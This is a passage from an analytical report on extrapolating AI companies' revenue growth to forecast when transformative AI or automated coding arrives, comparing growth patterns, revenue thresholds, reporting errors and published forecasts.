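The last column is finite because each doubling time is shorter than the one before by a constant proportion. With 10% acceleration, the infinitely many doublings together take only 11 times as long as the first, or 6.6 years, so the formula gives infinite revenue in July 2033.

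If AI speeds up its own revenue growth, each tenfold increase in the threshold delays the extrapolated date by less than the one before. With 10% acceleration, revenue takes 1.4 years to grow from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, 1.0 years to grow tenfold again and 0.7 years for the tenfold increase after that. With a 30% slowdown, each tenfold increase takes 3.3 times as long as the one before.

Acceleration also changes the dates less than a slowdown of the same size. Compared with constant growth, a 10% slowdown delays the $120 trillion date by 4.7 years, while a 10% acceleration brings it forward by 2.2 years. If a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely, their average date is later than the constant-growth date.

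### Why the curve has to break

The curve becomes implausible well before it reaches infinite revenue in July 2033. With 10% acceleration, revenue reaches $120 trillion in December 2030. If world GDP grew by 5% a year until then, it would reach $146 trillion, and AI companies' revenue would equal 82% of it. For their revenue to be only half of GDP, the world economy would have to grow by 19% a year, doubling in four years.

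The time it takes to build factories and power plants is another limit. On this curve, revenue is doubling every three months when it passes $120 trillion. New chip factories take years to build, so almost all the growth would eventually have to come from getting more revenue out of existing chips. Customers also need time to reorganize their work around AI, even if the AI improves overnight.

These limits matter little for a $1 trillion threshold, which revenue crosses only about three months earlier than it would at constant growth. They matter more at $10 trillion, where revenue on the curve is growing 7.4× a year. For thresholds near the size of the world economy, the dates fall close together mainly because the formula ignores everything that would slow growth.

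### Slow growth first, then fast

Growth could slow for years and then recover once a feedback loop becomes strong enough. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling of revenue, revenue reaches $2 trillion in May 2032 and is by then growing only 31% a year. If feedback then restores growth to 3× a year, revenue reaches $10 trillion in autumn 2033, after 6.9 years instead of the 14.8 it would take if growth kept slowing.

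The date depends mostly on how much revenue AI companies earn when feedback begins. The table shows the date for different revenue levels, with everything else kept the same and the wait in years in brackets.

| Revenue when feedback begins | Date feedback begins | $10 trillion | $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330 billion | Start of 2028 | 2031 (4.2) | 2033 (6.5) |
| $1 trillion | March 2030 | 2032 (5.4) | 2034 (7.6) |
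| $2 trillion | May 2032 | 2033 (6.9) | 2036 (9.2) |
| $5 trillion | September 2036 | 2037 (10.4) | 2039 (12.7) |
| $10 trillion | September 2041 | 2041 (14.8) | 2043 (17.0) |

If feedback begins at $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, revenue reaches $10 trillion 9.4 years later. Once feedback has begun, raising the threshold tenfold delays the date by only 2.1 years. The strength of the feedback also matters less than when it starts. If growth recovered to only 2× a year at $2 trillion, revenue would reach $10 trillion after 7.8 years, compared with 6.2 years if it recovered to 10×.

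The top row corresponds roughly to the AI Futures Project's view. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have a team of the best human researchers without AI. With a 30% slowdown, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would be about $330 billion at the end of 2027. The top row also assumes that faster research quickly increases sales, which might not happen.

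Erdil's view belongs near the bottom of the table, or below it, because Erdil argues that feedback needs broad automation first and so does little to hasten the full automation of remote work. This is right if feedback starts close to $20 trillion, Erdil's threshold. But even late feedback could bring the date forward considerably. With a 30% slowdown, the last doublings are the slowest, and going from $10 trillion to $20 trillion takes seven years without feedback. If feedback began at $10 trillion, revenue would reach $20 trillion after 15.4 years instead of 22.

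The revenue level also depends on how much of AI's value its sellers keep. If they earn only a tenth of what AI adds to GDP, as Greenblatt guesses, remote work could be fully automated when revenue is $2 trillion. In that case, Erdil's loop could begin by 2032 even with a 30% slowdown. Transformative AI would also have arrived by then, so a forecaster using a $10 trillion threshold would date it too late.

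So a forecaster who expects feedback needs a second threshold, for when feedback begins, and has no more data for choosing it than for choosing the first. Forecasts of when AI will take over research have also changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even then, the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which is what Lifland and colleagues now estimate.

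### Tying revenue to what AI can do

Because the August 2026 model of the AI Futures Project ties revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, feedback doesn't have to start at a chosen revenue. Revenue here means the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer, excluding chipmakers such as Nvidia. With a tenfold rise for every 15 points, the basic relation is:

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

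Revenue growth then depends on how fast the index rises. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The relation gives revenue growth of 8.6× a year at the faster rate and 2.5× at the slower one.

In the model, the index rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. Effective compute and revenue both grow more slowly if companies build data centers more slowly, and faster if AI speeds up software research. A projection of revenue based only on the date doesn't account for either change.

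The relation between the index and revenue probably won't hold if progress accelerates sharply. If AI sped up the August pace of 15 points a year by a factor of 1.7, the index would gain 25.5 points a year and, by this relation, revenue would grow 50× a year. Starting from $130 billion, revenue would pass world GDP in 21 months. Customers could hardly adopt AI that quickly, so revenue would probably lag behind what the AI could do.

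To get a date from the model, the forecasters guess how much the leading company will be earning when it reaches Automated Coder, meaning AI so useful for coding that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. They also estimate the date from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and from how much AI speeds up engineers. They trust the speedup most of the three measures.

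All three methods gave Kokotajlo roughly the same date for Automated Coder, around December 2027. Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion in August 2026, and the group's median growth of 5–7× a year would raise it to between $550 billion and $870 billion by December 2027. A revenue threshold that fits Kokotajlo's date is therefore probably in that range, or higher if growth speeds up before then.

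The model omits both the share of computing power that serves customers and the profit margin on that service. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even if both stayed constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of the index. The group allows for this by judgment, using a revenue growth factor of 5–7× a year. With the index rising 15 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue then takes 18 to 21 points instead of 15.

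That adjustment makes sense because some of the omitted drivers can't keep adding to growth. A company that raises the share of its computing power serving customers from 30% to 60% could double its revenue with the same models, but it can't double that share again. Shifting computing power from customers to its own research could halve its revenue just as its AI improves fastest. In the reference case at constant growth, halving revenue would delay every later crossing date by seven and a half months.

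One reader of the AI Futures Project's post argued that much of AI revenue in 2026 comes from trial projects at large businesses and from computing deals that suppliers finance, so revenue could keep rising even if AI did not improve. Revenue would then reach the Automated Coder threshold too early. Another reader pointed out that competition between companies with equally good models could hold revenue down however capable the models became. In that case, revenue would reach the threshold too late.

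By November, Lifland and colleagues were extrapolating researchers' self-reported speedups, the share of research tasks that AI performs, and AI's skill at choosing experiments. None of the simple extrapolations in their update uses revenue.

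## Which growth pattern do the revenue figures support so far?

The longer record favors acceleration, since the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster each year from 2024 to the middle of 2026. But in the three months since August it has grown at only about 2.4× a year, which favors a slowdown. Neither trend is enough to date a distant threshold yet, because constant growth and a 30% slowdown per doubling look much alike until revenue has doubled twice more.

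### Faster for two and a half years, then slower

You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. It grew 3.1× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025. By August 2026 it had reached $105 billion, a pace of 7.5× a year.

Since then Anthropic's run rate has risen from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of September and again at the end of November. The table splits 2026 into shorter periods, using the estimate by You and Bye of about $55 billion for the end of March.

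| Period | Combined run rate | Pace per year | Added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1× | $0.4 billion |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7× | $2 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 12× | $8 billion |
| April to July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 7× | $12 billion |
| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4× | $9 billion |

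The paces within 2026 are rough, and You and Bye warn against taking such short-term calculations literally. The table dates the $105 billion to the end of July, when Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion, but the 7.5× pace implies a date in mid-August. Starting from mid-August would raise the latest pace to 2.9×, while keeping the July start but ending the period on 30 November, and assuming no further growth at Anthropic, would lower it to 1.9×.

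From 2024 to August 2026, the growth rate *g* rose by about 16% with each doubling of revenue. If that continued, revenue would reach $10 trillion before the end of 2029. Within 2026, however, revenue has grown roughly linearly, by about $10 billion a month. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion in 2034 and would not reach $10 trillion this century. The extrapolated date therefore depends heavily on which months a forecaster uses.

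### Why growth slowed after July

The two companies' combined revenue has grown much more steadily than either company's own. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at about $71 billion at the end of September, which implies annualized growth of 1.7× in August and September, then 4.7× in October. OpenAI grew from just over $40 billion to about $50 billion by the end of September, then stalled. Together they grew at an annualized 2.3× in August and September and 2.5× in October.

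This looks partly like customers moving between rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames Anthropic's weak third quarter on a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's, and says he expected growth to pick up in the fourth. October's jump fits that expectation. OpenAI's stall coincided with a poor reception for GPT-6.2, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini cites. OpenAI disputes that its business stalled and says its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

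Growth in the two companies' combined revenue could have slowed because customers switched to a third company, but not because they switched between the two. Forlini reports that Google's latest model has been gaining market share, so revenue across the whole market may have grown faster than the two companies' total.

Anthropic's accounts confirm the slowdown without relying on run rates. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), revenue rises 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% to the third. Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.6× a year, compared with 2.4× for Anthropic's run rate from July to October. The quarterly figure is higher because it compares average sales in the third quarter with those in the second, so it includes the fast growth of May to July.

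Lower prices account for a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic says that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%.

A shortage of computing power might also have held sales back. Anthropic bought computing power under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term deals. It probably wouldn't have done that if it had spare capacity. If supply was the limit, growth could recover as new data centers open, whereas growth would keep slowing if the market was running out of new customers.

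### How reporting errors distort growth

A wrong revenue figure distorts an estimate of growth far more than it distorts a starting point. For example, news outlets first reported OpenAI's September run rate as $70 billion, which Mills later corrected to $50 billion.

If OpenAI's revenue was $70 billion at the end of September, adding Anthropic's $71 billion gives a total of $141 billion. That would be growth of 5.8× a year from the total of $105 billion two months earlier. If OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion, growth would be 2.3× a year. Starting from the reference case's $130 billion, revenue would reach $10 trillion in May 2029 at the higher rate and in January 2032 at the lower one. With growth held at 3× a year, a $20 billion error in the starting revenue would move the date by only about a month and a half.

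The error is so large because the $70 billion figure used Anthropic's method, while OpenAI's August figure used OpenAI's own. Part of the apparent growth therefore came from the change in method. Using either method throughout would have avoided most of the error.

Reports of booked revenue have been more accurate. Anthropic told investors in October that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). The figure in its filing was $16.956 billion, less than 1% higher.

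When Epoch AI estimated the companies' 2023 and 2024 revenue from media reports, its 90% ranges allowed for errors of about 30% in each figure and two weeks in each date. If the July and October totals were equally uncertain and their errors independent, the true annual rate of change over those three months could be anywhere from a fall of more than half to 13× growth. The recent totals are probably more accurate, since Anthropic's latest figures come from its own filing. But even errors of 10% would leave a range of 1.4× to 4.2× a year, which includes the reference case's 3×.

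Over longer periods the same errors matter less. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2023 as $1.6 billion in one analysis and $2 billion in another. Revenue reached $13 billion in August 2025, which means it grew 3.8× a year from the lower figure or 3.3× from the higher one. The starting figures differ by 25%, but both imply that OpenAI was more than tripling its revenue every year.

### What Anthropic says about its own growth

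Anthropic's filing contains no revenue forecast, but Ehsan reports that the company warns in it that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. This is weak evidence about the size or timing of a slowdown, because a company selling shares to the public has to list what could go wrong and can face lawsuits if it leaves something out. Still, the warning shows that Anthropic isn't asking investors to count on constant growth.

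According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, including about $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. The other $381 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027.

Anthropic could pay for these commitments without rapid growth. If its run rate doubled once, to $162 billion, and then stopped growing, the commitments would take up 72% of revenue. The company expects to grow, but its commitments fit every growth pattern from a steep slowdown to acceleration.

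### Do earlier companies and industries show a slowdown coming?

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year (You and Bye). That is a good reason to expect slower growth from a typical company, but it would have misled forecasters about OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI passed $1 billion in August 2023, and its revenue grew 3.4× a year over the next three years. Anthropic passed $1 billion in early 2025 and had multiplied its revenue about 80-fold by October 2026.

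Almost no companies have grown this fast with revenue of $50 billion or more, so the record of smaller companies is weak evidence of what comes next. Nvidia is an exception, having doubled its revenue in the year to October 2026 at several times the size of OpenAI or Anthropic. But its growth depends on the same AI boom, so it isn't independent evidence that such growth can last.

The internet industry is the best example of a sudden slowdown. According to Erdil, internet companies' worldwide revenue rose from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling every year on average. It is still below $10 trillion today, so growth since 2000 has averaged at most about 11% a year before adjusting for inflation.

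These figures give some support to the 30% slowdown in Erdil's middle forecast. With $1 billion and $10 trillion as the end points, the average growth rate *g* fell from 0.67 in the 1990s to 0.10 afterwards. Revenue doubled 6.6 times between the midpoints of the two periods, so growth slowed by about 25% per doubling.

But internet revenue growth fell abruptly when the dotcom boom ended. It doesn't seem to have slowed a little with each doubling, so a forecaster watching for gradual slowing might have had no warning. If AI revenue did the same, it would triple every year, just as it would under constant growth, until it reached $800 billion in July 2028. It would then grow 11% a year and reach $10 trillion in 2053.

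### Testing Erdil's three curves on Nvidia

In April 2025, Erdil published three curves for Nvidia's revenue: a straight line rising by $20 billion of annualized revenue every quarter, a constant growth rate that reaches $20 trillion in seven to eight years, and the middle forecast between them.

NVIDIA has since reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025, $96.2 billion for July 2026 and $115.8 billion for October 2026. The table multiplies these quarterly figures by four and compares them with the three curves. Each curve starts from the January 2025 annualized revenue of $157 billion, and the two that bend upward initially grow 1.9× a year.

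| Quarter ending | Straight line | 30% slowdown | Constant growth | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $217 billion | $242 billion | $255 billion | $228 billion |
| July 2026 | $277 billion | $345 billion | $414 billion | $385 billion |
| October 2026 | $297 billion | $383 billion | $487 billion | $463 billion |

The straight-line forecast is now far too low. Nvidia's annualized revenue rose by $78 billion in the latest quarter alone, about four times the increase Erdil observed. Its revenue is 21% above the middle forecast, only 5% below the constant-growth forecast, and within the range implied by Erdil's estimate of seven to eight years.

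A year earlier, the same test favored slower growth. In October 2025, Nvidia's revenue was between the straight line and the middle forecast. Someone judging the curves then would have considered the slowdown confirmed, but they would have been wrong, as the following year's revenue showed. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue has followed a nearly straight line during 2026, but for less than half as long as Nvidia's had when Erdil wrote, so this trend is even less reliable.

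The result could also change again soon. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter ending in January 2027, which includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Over a normal 13 weeks, revenue would be about $121 billion, only 4% more than in the previous quarter. That is $483 billion annualized, about midway between the middle curve ($423 billion) and constant growth ($572 billion). Actual revenue could be higher, because companies often beat their own forecasts and this one assumes no sales of data center processors to China.

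Even a clear result for Nvidia would be weak evidence about AI companies' revenue at the same date. Their suppliers and investors buy chips because they expect future sales, so Nvidia's revenue can keep growing for a while after demand for AI slows, and then fall quickly.

### One growth spurt after another

You and Bye suggest that the burst of growth in 2026 may be one in a series of stacked S-curves, which would explain both the long acceleration and the recent slowdown. They suggest the burst began when coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, became good enough to be widely useful. That happened around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

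ChatGPT set off an early burst of growth in OpenAI's revenue. Epoch AI tested whether one constant growth rate or two better described that revenue from March 2023 to August 2025, penalizing the second rate for its extra complexity. Two rates fitted better, with revenue growing 13.8× a year until the end of 2023 and 3.2× a year after that.

OpenAI's growth after that break is a reason not to extrapolate the slowdown of recent months. It dropped steeply and then stayed near 3.2× a year for 19 months, while revenue doubled more than twice. If growth had slowed by 30% per doubling, it would have fallen by more than half in that time. If the burst from coding agents ends in the same way, growth could settle at 2× or 3× a year instead of continuing to fall.

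In August, You and Bye wrote that the coding boom might settle down very quickly in the coming months. The revenue figures since then are consistent with that, but a shortage of computing power or a few disappointing models could have produced much the same figures. The next burst might come from AI that can carry out large projects or do office work beyond coding. Two bursts, about three years apart, are too few to predict when a third will come or how large it will be.

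### Which growth rates would settle it?

In the reference case, revenue reaches $260 billion in July 2027 with constant growth and a month and a half later with a 30% slowdown. The two patterns reach $520 billion seven months apart and $10 trillion almost 11 years apart. Today's figures fall in the early part of the curves, where the two patterns hardly differ.

A forecaster can learn more from how fast revenue is growing when it reaches each level than from the date it gets there. The table shows the yearly growth factor at each level for several patterns, all starting from 3× at $130 billion. On the Gompertz curve, the growth rate halves every two years.

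| Growth pattern | At $260 billion | At $520 billion | At $1.04 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% acceleration per doubling | 3.3× | 3.8× | 4.3× | 2029 |
| Constant | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 2030 |
| Logistic, $15 trillion ceiling | 3.0× | 2.9× | 2.8× | 2031 |
| 10% slowdown per doubling | 2.7× | 2.4× | 2.2× | 2032 |
| 20% slowdown per doubling | 2.4× | 2.0× | 1.8× | 2035 |
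| 30% slowdown per doubling | 2.2× | 1.7× | 1.5× | 2041 |
| Gompertz, $3.1 trillion ceiling | 2.4× | 1.9× | 1.5× | Never |

The first doubling of revenue probably won't be enough to tell constant growth from a 30% slowdown. Growth over that doubling would average 3× a year if constant and 2.5× with the slowdown. If each revenue figure could be off by 10% either way, the ranges around those averages would overlap. Counting OpenAI's partner sales by Anthropic's method would raise today's total by 15%, enough to hide the whole difference between the dates when the two cases reach $260 billion.

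The second doubling, from $260 billion to $520 billion, should distinguish constant growth from a 30% slowdown. Over that doubling, revenue would grow 3× a year if growth is constant and an average of 1.9× a year with the slowdown, a difference too large for errors of 10% to explain. If revenue is still nearly tripling each year when it reaches $520 billion, the slowdown is ruled out, while a rate of 1.7× at that point would rule out constant growth.

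Some growth patterns would remain hard to tell apart even though they lead to very different revenues later. At $1.04 trillion, revenue grows 1.5× a year under both the 30% slowdown and the Gompertz curve, but it reaches $10 trillion in 2041 under the slowdown and never does under the Gompertz curve. The two become easy to distinguish only around $2 trillion, when annual growth is 1.3× under the slowdown and 1.15× under the Gompertz curve.

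The test also needs an accurate growth rate for today. Growth of 2.4× at $260 billion would mean a 20% slowdown if the current rate is 3×, but no slowdown if it is already 2.4×. Starting from 2.4×, constant growth would take revenue to $10 trillion in late 2031, and a 30% slowdown would delay that until 2045. The growth rates that indicate a 30% slowdown would also be lower, about 1.9× at $260 billion and 1.5× at $520 billion.

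If growth starts at 3×, revenue will reach $520 billion in March 2028 at a constant rate and in October 2028 with a 30% slowdown. Reaching it after October 2028 would mean that growth had slowed faster than in Erdil's middle forecast or had started below 3×.

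## How can a forecast allow for doubt about both the threshold and the growth pattern?

A forecaster who is unsure about the threshold and the growth pattern can assign probabilities to several options for each, then calculate the chance that revenue will have crossed the threshold by any given date. With thresholds from $1 trillion to $10 trillion and even odds on constant growth and a 30% slowdown per doubling, the median crossing date in the reference case is September 2030, with a one in ten chance that the crossing comes after March 2038.

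### Combining thresholds and growth patterns

This example spreads the threshold evenly on a logarithmic scale. A threshold between $1 trillion and $2 trillion is then as likely as one between $2 trillion and $4 trillion, and half the probability lies below $3.2 trillion. A logarithmic scale makes sense because forecasters calculate their thresholds by multiplying rough guesses, so their errors are more likely to scale with the threshold than to be a fixed number of dollars.

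The range covers exactly one factor of ten, which keeps the arithmetic simple. At any date, the share of thresholds that revenue has passed is

share passed = log₁₀(revenue ÷ $1 trillion)

with results below zero counted as zero and results above one counted as one. The chance that the crossing has happened is the average of this share across the growth patterns, weighted by their probabilities.

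After 3.8 years, revenue reaches $8.5 trillion if it triples every year, which is above 93% of the thresholds, but only $1.2 trillion with the slowdown, which is above 8% of them. If the two growth patterns are equally likely, the chance that revenue has passed the threshold by then is 50%, so the median wait is 3.8 years. After 11.3 years, revenue is above every threshold with constant growth and above 80% of them with slowing growth, so the overall chance is 90%.

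If growth is certain to stay constant, the wait is between 1.9 and 4.0 years, with a median of 2.9. If growth is certain to slow, the wait is between 3.3 and 14.8 years, with a median of 7.4. Doubt about the threshold matters little in the constant case because revenue grows through the lower half of the threshold range, from $1 trillion to $3.2 trillion, in about a year and through the upper half in about another year. If growth slows, the lower half takes 4.1 years and the upper half takes 7.4.

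A wait of more than ten years has a probability of 14% and requires both a slowdown in growth and a threshold above $5.2 trillion.

The table shows how the wait in years changes with the odds.

| Chance of a 30% slowdown | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 | Oct 2029 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 3.3 | 8.5 | Mar 2030 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 11.3 | Sept 2030 |
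| 75% | 2.7 | 5.7 | 12.3 | Aug 2032 |
| 100% | 3.9 | 7.4 | 12.9 | Apr 2034 |

Raising the chance of a slowdown from 25% to 50% delays the median date by six months, but raising it from 50% to 75% delays it by almost two years. The median stays among the constant-growth dates, which all fall within about two years of each other, until the chance of a slowdown reaches 56%. Above that, it moves into the slowdown dates, which are much more spread out.

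The 90th percentile is most sensitive to the chance of a slowdown when that chance is small. Raising the chance from zero to 25% moves the 90th percentile from 3.7 to 8.5 years, and raising it from 25% to 100% adds only another 4.4 years. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is unlikely should therefore still report a long tail of late dates.

### How much the other assumptions matter

Spreading the thresholds evenly in dollars would put half of them above $5.5 trillion. The median wait would hardly change, at 3.9 years, but the 90th percentile would rise from 11.3 years to 13.2. Keeping the logarithmic scale but raising the upper limit from $10 trillion to $100 trillion would have a larger effect, increasing the median wait to 5.4 years and the 90th percentile to 32.

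If we also allow for doubt about the growth pattern, with growth equally likely to stay constant, to slow by 30% per doubling or to accelerate by 10% per doubling, the median wait falls to about three years. The 90th percentile falls only to 9.8 years, because the slowdown has a one-in-three chance.

Revenue might also level off below the threshold. Suppose there is a 20% chance that revenue follows the Gompertz curve with a ceiling of $3.1 trillion, and the other two patterns in the original example have a 40% chance each. About half of the thresholds are above the ceiling, so there is a 10% chance that revenue never reaches the threshold. The median wait is still 4.3 years, but the 90th percentile no longer has a date. The average wait can't be calculated either, so the median is a better summary.

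All these calculations treat the threshold and the growth pattern as independent. A forecaster might reasonably link them, because revenue that crosses a threshold slowly is weaker evidence of transformative AI and may call for a higher threshold. If growth slowed only in cases where the threshold was above $3.2 trillion, the 90th percentile in the original example would rise from 11.3 to 12.9 years.

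### Changing the odds as revenue figures arrive

In the reference case, revenue in December 2027 would be $390 billion with constant growth and $311 billion with a 30% slowdown. Suppose the reported figure is $311 billion, and the forecaster allows a standard error of 15% for reporting mistakes and ordinary fluctuations. That figure is about 3.2 times as likely under the slowdown as under constant growth. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio, so a forecaster who started with even odds would now put the chance of a slowdown at 76%.

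With those odds, the median crossing date moves from September 2030 to September 2032. If the reported figure were $390 billion instead, the chance of constant growth would rise to 76%, but the median would move only seven months earlier, to February 2030. One year's results could therefore delay the forecast date much more than they could advance it.

### How forecasters have dealt with the doubt

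The margin of error on a fitted growth rate covers only a small part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI fits an exponential trend to each company's revenue from the point where it first reported $1 billion, and gives 90% intervals of 3.3× to 3.6× a year for OpenAI and 8× to 12× for Anthropic. Using one end of OpenAI's interval rather than the other would move the $10 trillion date in the reference case by three months. A 30% slowdown delays that date by almost 11 years, but the interval doesn't allow for a slowdown because the fit assumes exponential growth.

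Forecasts based on AI capabilities have the same problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's model for depending too heavily on a parameter that determines whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows at an increasing rate. Changing that parameter alone could move the predicted date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

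Greenblatt gives a roughly 35% chance that US revenue passes $600 billion before 2030, with no slowdown until then. This estimate combines a growth pattern and a threshold. Using 35% as the chance of constant growth in the worked example would give a median of October 2031. That is probably too early, because $600 billion of US revenue corresponds to only about $1.2 trillion worldwide, and growth could continue without slowing until then but slow well before revenue reaches $10 trillion.

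Greenblatt's deadline has also become easier to meet. In the reference case, worldwide revenue would reach $1.2 trillion in November 2029 even if growth slowed by 20% with each doubling, so meeting the deadline would not show that growth had stayed exponential.

The chance of reaching a revenue level can also differ from the chance of reaching the milestone it is meant to signal. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the start of 2029 at about 15%, down from about 25% at the start of 2025. This deadline is a year earlier than the one for revenue, which explains some of the gap between the two chances. But Greenblatt may also think AI companies could earn $600 billion in the US before AI can do all of their research.

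Erdil forecasts a 30% chance that remote work will be fully automated within ten years, with a median of about 20 years. If Nvidia's revenue were the only evidence and the threshold were $20 trillion, this forecast would imply a 30% chance that growth slows by less than 7.5% per doubling and a 50% chance that it slows by less than 22%.

But the same probabilities could reflect doubt about the threshold. If the right threshold were $2 trillion, Nvidia's revenue would reach it in about eight years even with a 30% slowdown. Someone who thinks growth will slow sharply but isn't sure about the threshold could therefore agree with Erdil's 30%.

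### How much weight should revenue get?

The AI Futures Project allows for doubt by combining methods. In August 2026 it pooled its three forecasts of Automated Coder, based on revenue, coding speedup and task length, using weights that each forecaster chose. Coding speedup got the most weight, partly because the level of speedup that corresponds to Automated Coder is clearer than the level of revenue. Kokotajlo gave it 49.9%, according to figures from the model's website that a reader quoted in a comment on the project's post.

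The group's simplest speedup model helps explain the preference. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coding twice as fast today, that the excess over 1× doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to a 20× speedup. Using the 32× speedup from the group's full model instead would delay the date by only three and a half months. A tenfold error in the revenue threshold, by contrast, would move the date by 14 to 17 months at the group's growth rate of 5–7× a year.

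Today's coding speedup is much harder to measure than revenue. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04× to 1.2×, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average speedup of 4× in April. Starting the simple model from 4× instead of 1.2× brings the date forward by more than a year and a half. It therefore makes sense to use both methods, since revenue gives a fairly reliable starting point and coding speedup gives a clearer end point.

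Kokotajlo takes the close agreement between the three methods as some reason for confidence. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward parameters that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results first. The revenue threshold is especially open to this bias because they had to guess it.

The forecasts still have long tails. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for Automated Coder, assuming progress is as fast as technically feasible.

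| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 |
| Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 |

These dates include adjustments for things the model leaves out. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A revenue forecast built from two simple curves needs at least as large an allowance for error.

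In November, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model and its parameter distributions but discarded simulations that didn't match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. When they also required a 1.2× speedup in May 2026, the median moved later, because this ruled out many of the simulations in which progress was accelerating fastest. Filtering like this can change a method's weight in the forecast without anyone choosing a new one, because a method whose simulations rarely match the evidence will have few left.

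### What to report with a date

A forecaster should state the threshold with the date, because very different forecasts can give the same year. "AI revenue points to 2030" could mean that revenue triples every year and reaches $10 trillion in November 2030, or that growth slows by 30% per doubling and revenue reaches $1 trillion in March 2030.

A forecast can give dates for two thresholds a factor of ten apart, such as $1 trillion and $10 trillion, to show how fast revenue is assumed to grow between them. A gap of two years implies that growth stays close to 3× a year, while a gap of more than a decade implies a steep slowdown. Readers who prefer a threshold between the two can also estimate their own date.

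The forecaster should also report how fast revenue is growing when it crosses the threshold, because this determines how much a slightly higher threshold would delay the forecast date. In Erdil's middle forecast, Nvidia's revenue is growing only about 5.5% a year when it reaches $20 trillion, so raising the threshold by 10% would delay the date by 1.8 years.

For the worked example, the report would look like this:

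| Growth pattern | Probability | Reaches $1 trillion | Yearly growth then | Reaches $10 trillion | Yearly growth then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | Oct 2028 | 200% | Nov 2030 | 200% |
| 30% slowdown per doubling | 50% | Mar 2030 | 47% | Sept 2041 | 12% |
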